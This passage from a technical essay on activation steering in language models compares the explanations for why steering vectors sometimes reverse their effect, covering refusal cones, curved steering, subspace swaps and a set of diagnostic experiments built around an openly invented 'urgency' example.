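Weekdays are also an easy case for Gupta and colleagues, since there are only seven. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. The dispute matters less for steering, because the fixed Monday-to-Tuesday vector moves Thursday backward through the week whether the space between the days is meaningful or empty.

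### Refusal as a cone of directions

Refusal is closer to the behaviours that people usually steer, and there is evidence that it too has more than one dimension. Arditi and colleagues had described a single refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions bᵢ in non-negative amounts:

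r = Σ λᵢbᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Every direction in the cone has to pass two tests. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it from the activations should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The researchers found these directions by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. They started with random vectors and adjusted them until both the bᵢ and random mixtures of them passed the tests.

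Averaging refusal directions works in a cone, unlike on the circle, where the steps from one day to the next average to zero. The average of refusal directions in a cone is another non-negative mixture, so it is still a refusal direction. If different requests shift the activation along different parts of the cone, a mean-difference vector will still work for all of them.

A single linear score can produce a cone. Suppose the model refuses whenever x + y is greater than 4, and a harmful request has the activation (3, 3), with a score of 6. Adding any vector with non-negative coordinates raises the score. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), with a score of 3, and removing (0.71, 0.71) leaves (0, 0). The model stops refusing in both cases, as it would for any direction in between. This explanation is less plausible for a cone with many dimensions. With five equally important directions,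 removing one lowers the score by only a fifth, so the threshold would have to be just below the usual score. *The Geometry of Refusal* also reports refusal directions that are unaffected by interventions on each other, which suggests several mechanisms instead of one score.

Refusal may therefore be multi-dimensional, but its dimensions give an experimenter more vectors that work, so the cone does not explain steering failures.

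### Curved steering for two-sided behaviours

Most of the recorded failures involve behaviours with two sides, such as power-seeking or its absence. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested curved steering on these behaviours. The method maps activations into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, which can make a curved arrangement straighter. It computes a mean-difference vector in that space, adds it, maps the result approximately back, and restores whatever part of the original activation the mapping lost. Adding the same vector in the new space changes the original activations differently depending on where they start.

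Raval and colleagues first argue that activation space is not flat. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then compared the shortest path between two points along the learned surface with the straight line between them. The ratio of these distances was often far from 1. But they define the ratio with the path measured in the units of the activation space and the straight line measured in the compressed coordinates. If distances in the compressed coordinates are half as large, the ratio is 2 everywhere, even on a flat surface. Their path lengths also increase where the autoencoders disagree, which may happen in regions with little data. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of curvature, and a concept can have a direction even if the activations as a whole form a curved cloud.

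On artificial data with controlled curvature, the method performed as the researchers expected. The two kinds of steering did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but straight steering got much worse on strongly curved ones. Results in two small language models were mixed. The table's upper four rows give the rise in the target answer's probability, in percentage points, and the lower four give the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

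| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
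| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 5 and the same in 1. Its advantage was clearest on two-option questions. For corrigibility, it had its largest gain in one model but did slightly worse than straight steering in the other, which suggests that the shape of the concept alone doesn't decide the outcome.

The straight baseline also looks weak in the Phi model, where it shifted none of the four behaviours by more than 3 points. Raval and colleagues steered each model at one layer, which they chose because it separated the concepts well. Good separation does not reliably predict where steering works, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap. As with other methods that adapt to the input, a gain could also come from a behaviour that covers several linear concepts. The results are average effects, so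 we cannot tell from them whether curved steering reversed on fewer questions.

### Do curves explain the recorded failures?

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the brittleness, incoherence and side effects of linear steering to the mismatch between straight vectors and curved representations. Their evidence comes from ordered and cyclic concepts, and they leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion for future work. It is not obvious that their explanation extends to these behaviours, because if a model stored a behaviour and its opposite at one point each, the two points would lie on a straight line and there would be no curve for linear steering to miss.

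A feature needs more than two values to form a curve, and a behaviour that varies by degree could provide them. For example, a model might place replies along a curve from mildly to extremely sycophantic. The mean-difference vector would then cut across the curve, and a large α would move the activation off it. This could well explain damaged text and effects that rise and then fall, but it is less likely to explain reversals. If the curve is an arc of a circle and the vector joins its two ends, the vector points backwards along part of the arc only if the arc is longer than a semicircle.

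Context could also supply the extra values. Suppose that a question's topic determines where an activation starts on a circle, and that showing the behaviour always moves the activation a short way around the circle. If the topics are spread evenly over 240° of the circle, the direction of this move varies by up to 120° on either side of the average. The mean-difference vector then points the wrong way for a quarter of the questions, well within the range Braun and colleagues found. The average cosine between a question's direction and the vector would be about 0.41. The lengths Braun and colleagues report imply an average cosine of roughly 0.5 for the behaviours that steered best and less than 0.25 for those that steered worst.

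The numbers are consistent with the curved explanation, but also with others. In the earlier example with answer letters, the average cosine was 0.45 even though the behaviour was perfectly linear. The directions would have to change in an orderly way with the topic to support the curved explanation, and an average cosine cannot show whether they do.

The most relevant measurement for behaviours is the rotation that Robertson and colleagues found from one question to the next. It accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how well different concepts steer. Even if curved representations caused all of the rotation, most of that variation would need another explanation.

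## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs because the vector is badly estimated, concepts overlap, later layers respond differently depending on context, or the representation is curved. Counting these reversals therefore does not identify the cause. Experimenters need tests for which these explanations predict different results, and controls for the ways each test can mislead.

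We illustrate six such tests with one invented example, so all the results for urgency below are fictional. A model reads short stories about people with deadlines, and an experimenter steers it at layer 12 with a mean-difference vector for urgency. The score is the log-odds that the character acts "now" rather than "later". Steering raises the score on average but lowers it on 30% of 1,000 stories.

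### Sorting failures without steering

Billa tried to classify steering failures in advance with two accuracy measures for each layer. Linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first. For non-linear accuracy, he trained a small network to adjust the activation before it goes through the model's output step. If both are low, he concludes that the model has not yet represented the concept and that no method can steer it at that layer. If linear accuracy is high, a mean-difference vector should work. If only non-linear accuracy is high, he concludes that the model encodes the concept non-linearly and that a mean-difference vector will fail.

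The rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between a concept's best linear accuracy and its steering effect partly reflect families where both were close to zero. Among families with a peak linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the five models but only about 0.5 in the other two. Depth also accounts for some of the correlation across layers, because accuracy and steering effects both rise towards the end of the network. In the small Gemma model, the rank correlation across layers and concepts fell from 0.78 to a partial correlation of 0.51 when Billa controlled for depth.

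A gap between the two accuracies does not establish non-linear encoding, because the model could store the concept along a direction that later layers rotate to align with the output. A fairer comparison would train a linear adjustment of the same size on the same prompts and count only the accuracy that the non-linear network gains over the linear one.

Billa tried the tuned lens, a learned linear adjustment for each layer. With it, answers appeared two to five layers earlier, but a gap remained. He had trained the lens to predict the model's output on general text, not to find these concepts. His linear probes, which he trained on the concepts, were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. This favours a linear code, though the probes may have had an easy task. In the steering tests, 423 of the 433 sequence prompts did not have the target answer.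 If the probes had to separate the same two groups, always choosing the larger one would be right 98% of the time.

A linear code would not by itself explain the steering failures. If later layers rotated the concept's direction to align with the output, they would rotate an added vector too, so steering at the middle layers should work, but Billa found almost no effect there. Later layers may overwrite the change, or they may get the concept from another token.

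### More and better-balanced examples

The easiest test is to improve the examples. The experimenter makes urgency vectors from 50, 250 and 1,000 pairs of texts, then another from 1,000 pairs balanced for topic, length, tone and answer wording. The experimenter gives all the vectors the same norm, adds them at the same layer and uses the same test stories. Comparing the two vectors made from 1,000 pairs separates the effect of balancing from that of extra data.

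Using more pairs should remove the reversals if noise caused them, but only balancing should help if confounding did. Neither change should help much if the vector was already right and the problem comes from overlap, context or curvature. Agreement between the pairs cannot replace this test, since a confound that all the pairs share makes them agree more.

For urgency, increasing the number of pairs from 250 to 1,000 reduces reversals from 30% to 29%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference could be chance. Balancing reduces reversals to 22%, so about a quarter of the original reversals came from confounded examples.

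### One vector trained on many contexts

Even a better method of averaging might miss a good vector, so the experimenter can use gradient descent to search for a single vector that raises the score on several hundred stories at once. The experimenter then tests this vector on stories with new topics and different answer words. Training a separate vector for each test story shows how much any vector could achieve on that story.

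If one trained vector works on the new stories, the earlier vector was at fault and a fixed direction is enough. This conclusion holds only if the vector's length is limited, because a long vector can succeed by changing the character's preference along with the weather. In the weather example, the output was the product of heat and the character's liking for heat. If each is +1 or −1, adding (5, 5) raises the output in all four combinations. For a hot story about someone who dislikes heat, the output goes from −1 to 6 × 4 = 24. To raise the output in every case, a vector has to be longer than 2.8, the largest distance between any two of the four starting points.

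Training a vector can also overcome the effects of overlap without finding the concept's direction. In the earlier example with three concepts in a plane, adding the exact direction a₁ lowered the score when the second concept was present. Adding (0.5, 0.87) raises the score by 1.5 when no concept is present and by 1 when the second concept is present. But this vector increases the projection on the second concept as much as on the first. The experimenter therefore has to measure the vector's effect on other concepts too, not just on the score it was trained to raise.

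The trained urgency vector reverses on 20% of the training stories and 21% of the new ones, while separate vectors reverse on 1%. This makes it less likely that a better fixed vector exists, although failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

### Why a successful vector need not be the concept's direction

Even if the trained vector had worked everywhere, it might not have been the direction in which the model stores urgency. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one direction. A small push v changes the logits by Jv, where J is the Jacobian. If some other vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

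J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect even though they are 79° apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different vectors can have similar steering effects on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each trait, they added ten random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the steering vector and used classifiers to rate the trait in the replies. The ratings changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared mean-difference vectors with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the ratings differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

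These results are weaker than they seem because they compare steered replies with other steered replies, so two vectors that had no effect would also count as equivalent. In a stricter test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as the steering vector and measured how far the logits moved. Adding this supposedly harmless vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the logits under v were closer to those under v + u than to those under a random vector of the same length as v. But a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to v, so it is about 1.41 times as far from v as v + u is. If the model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the first logit distance to the second would be about 1/1.41, or 0.71. In the Qwen model, the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

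They estimated the number of unused directions from the variation in activations over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 3,897 of the Llama model's 4,096 dimensions would have looked unused even if the later layers used them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* supports the general argument better because it measured the later layers' response and found that a few dozen directions account for most of it. Many different vectors can therefore have nearly the same effect, even if adding a randomly chosen vector is not harmless.

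### A probe at a later layer

To find out what happens to urgency after steering, the experimenter can train linear probes at several later layers on ordinary text and apply them to steered runs. The main difficulty is that the added vector stays in the residual stream. If a later activation changes by αv + r, where r is everything the later layers wrote differently because of steering, then the score of a probe w changes by

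α(w·v) + w·r.

The α(w·v) part would be there even if no later layer had responded to the vector, so the experimenter should report w·r separately. The experiment has two controls. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance changes the probe's reading, and rewriting the story to be more urgent shows how much the reading should change.

If the steering vector is badly estimated, w·r should be small, or the readings of probes for other concepts should change as well. If urgency's direction overlaps with those of other concepts, probe readings should also change, but mainly for those concepts. If later layers use urgency differently in each context, w·r should be about the same whether steering succeeds or has the opposite effect, and only the output should differ. If a concept's values lie on a curve, steering should move the value forward from some starting points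 and backward from others.

The same measurement would help explain the results in Billa's middle layers. If w·r cancels the added vector, later layers are undoing the change. If the probe still detects the new answer near the end of the network but the model outputs the old one, the model is probably using another copy of the information. A probe can be inaccurate on activations unlike those it was trained on, so this test works best at steering strengths that keep the activation within the normal range.

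In the urgency model, a probe at layer 20 shows that the later layers added the same amount of urgency to the residual stream whether or not the score reversed, so the concept moved as intended on all the stories.

### Swapping subspaces between inputs

Steering adds a fixed amount of a concept, whereas a swap gives one input the value that another input has. To copy the value from story A into story B along a unit vector v, the experimenter computes

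h_B' = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

For a subspace with more dimensions, the experimenter adds one such term for each of several perpendicular unit vectors. Gradient descent can find these vectors from many pairs of stories, and the test must use different pairs.

The output should match what the model does when someone rewrites story B to have A's urgency. This comparison matters for context-dependent concepts. In the weather example, swapping heat and rewriting the weather both lower the log-odds of "happy" for a character who dislikes heat, so the swap has worked.

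Swapping different numbers of dimensions between inputs can show how many a concept needs. On the weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Copying only Thursday's first coordinate into Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday exactly. Going from one dimension to two should therefore clearly improve the swap for a circular concept, but not for a concept with a single direction. If concepts overlap, a one-dimensional swap also copies some interference from the other input, so adding dimensions may improve the result gradually.

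Larger subspaces have a built-in advantage because swapping every dimension replaces the whole activation. Random subspaces of the same size control for this.

### Swaps that use an inactive pathway

A swap can change the output correctly by a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. Only the third value carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

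Suppose we swap from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Swapping along the third value changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes it to (3, 2, 1) instead, and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In this second swap, the difference between the inputs in the unused first value changes the inactive second value from 0 to 2.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Each test sentence mentions two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The researchers trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in the hidden units of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and the other in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much swapping the values along each direction reduced the model's preference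 for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

| Swap | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that the chosen later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Unlike the residual direction, the MLP direction depended heavily on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that we can infer little from a successful swap there about what training stored in the MLP.

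Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. The MLP swap changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component that shifts the log-odds by almost half still matters, because several such components together could change the answer.

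The reply also applies the test of removing ignored parts to the copying network. Both sides consider the third hidden value's direction genuine, but removing its ignored part leaves only 20% of the effect. This calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length, although the swap formula requires a unit vector. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the full effect. The misleading direction would keep 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling, so the test does not identify it as misleading either way. Because the network has only one output, removing the ignored part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The example is therefore too small to settle whether the test is sound in a language model.

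The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because everything computed so far for a token passes through it. The reply adds that a direction should be trained on many examples and tested on a separate set, since one trained on a single pair of facts can just learn to return the other fact's answer.

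The experimenter follows this advice for urgency, using pairs of stories in which the rewrite changes which answer is more likely. On new pairs, the one-dimensional swap makes the same change in 88% of cases, a two-dimensional swap in 89%, and an eight-dimensional swap in 90%. Swapping random subspaces of the same sizes almost never does. In most stories where steering had the opposite effect, rewriting the story also made "later" more likely. These stories are mainly about people who put things off under pressure.

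### Straight and curved paths with the same endpoints

The swap tests how many dimensions a concept needs, but not whether its values lie on a curve. To test for a curve, an experimenter could write stories with five levels of urgency, average the activations at each level, and fit a line and a curve to the averages for levels 1, 3 and 5. The experimenter would then move activations from level 1 to level 5 along each path. Both paths should start and end at the same activations, have the same number of steps and change the same dimensions. The weekday experiments did not fully meet these conditions.

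The test then uses levels 2 and 4. If urgency is curved, the curved path should pass closer to the activations at those levels than the straight path does, and its outputs should be more like the outputs at those levels. Curves that bend by the same amount in random directions serve as a control. Neither the other explanations nor a flat subspace of several dimensions predicts a consistent advantage for the curve. Because the curved and straight paths have the same endpoints, this test cannot by itself explain reversals at full strength. For urgency, the curved path does no better than the straight one.

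A sufficiently flexible curve would fit almost anything, and other flexible maps have the same problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study swaps in which the experimenter rearranges the activation with a trained map, swaps part of the result, and then reverses the map. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any proposed algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input has its own activation and that every output is reachable from each layer. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted map can send each activation wherever the proposed algorithm requires.

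The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps were 100% accurate on the two-name task in language models with random, untrained weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. The maps still had limits in practice, since accuracy for one algorithm for a simpler task stayed near chance with every map tested.

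Sutter and colleagues conclude that once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A critic therefore cannot refute the linear representation hypothesis merely by finding a non-linear map that works better, though this does not show that concepts are linear. The critic should choose the family of maps in advance, test the map on new inputs and fit the same map to an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy does equally well, the structure probably comes from the map itself.

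### Models trained with known features

All these tests need calibration, because nobody knows how often they would misclassify a curved concept as linear. Experimenters can measure this by training small transformers in which the cause of steering failure is known. Artificial activations with known overlap are not enough, because there are no later layers to respond to steering.

One group of models stores urgency along a clean direction, but the examples used for the steering vector are confounded. A second group has more concepts than dimensions. In a third, urgency has a direction, but its effect on the answer depends on the character. The last group arranges the levels of urgency on a curve. The experimenter has to impose the arrangement at one layer and then train the later layers, because a network trained only on the task might store the concept differently. Someone who doesn't know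 which model has which fault then runs the other five tests. Models without faults serve as the control, and several training runs of each kind show how much the results vary by chance.

Small models may not fail the way large ones do, and a real failure can have several causes at once. Still, these models would show which tests work when the answer is known.

### From predictions to a verdict

| Experiment | Badly estimated direction | Overlapping concepts | Context-dependent later layers | Curved or multi-dimensional feature |
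|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and better-balanced examples | Fewer reversals | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| One vector trained on many contexts | Works on new contexts | May work, but also raises other concepts | Fails on some new contexts unless very long | Can set a target value, but cannot shift every value the same way |
| Probe at a later layer | Concept hardly moves, or unrelated concepts move too | Overlapping concepts move too | Concept moves on every input, but the output does not follow | Concept moves forward from some values and backward from others |
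| Subspace swap, compared with rewritten text | One well-chosen dimension is enough | More dimensions help gradually | One dimension is enough | Clear gain from one dimension to two or more |
| Straight against curved path | No difference | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | Curve is better, unless the feature is flat |
| Known features: what should reproduce the failure | Confounded or too few examples | More concepts than dimensions | A rule that reverses with context | Values arranged on a circle or curve |

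No single row separates all four explanations. For example, a one-dimensional swap works whether the direction was badly estimated or the layers are context-dependent, but a fixed vector trained on many contexts should work only if the direction was badly estimated.

For urgency, balancing the examples removed some reversals, so bad estimation explains part of the failure. The rest of the results fit the column for context-dependent layers. To turn this into a probability, suppose the experimenter trained 100 small models of each kind, and the combination of results seen for the remaining reversals appeared in the following numbers of them:

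| Known cause | Models with the same results | Probability if all four causes were equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | 2 | 0.025 |
| Overlapping concepts | 6 | 0.075 |
| Context-dependent later layers | 60 | 0.75 |
| Curved or multi-dimensional feature | 12 | 0.15 |

For this invented concept, the model probably stores urgency along one direction and uses it differently depending on the character. Counting whole combinations of results accounts for the dependence between the five tests. But the 0.75 is reliable only if one of these four causes is responsible and the small models resemble the real one.

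The experimenter can check the conclusion by predicting which new stories will reverse, using only a description of how each character behaves under pressure. Since 22% of stories reverse, always predicting "no reversal" would be right 78% of the time. If predictions from the descriptions are right for 95% of stories, context dependence is a good explanation. If they are right for no more than 78%, the experimenter has not yet found the part of the context that matters.
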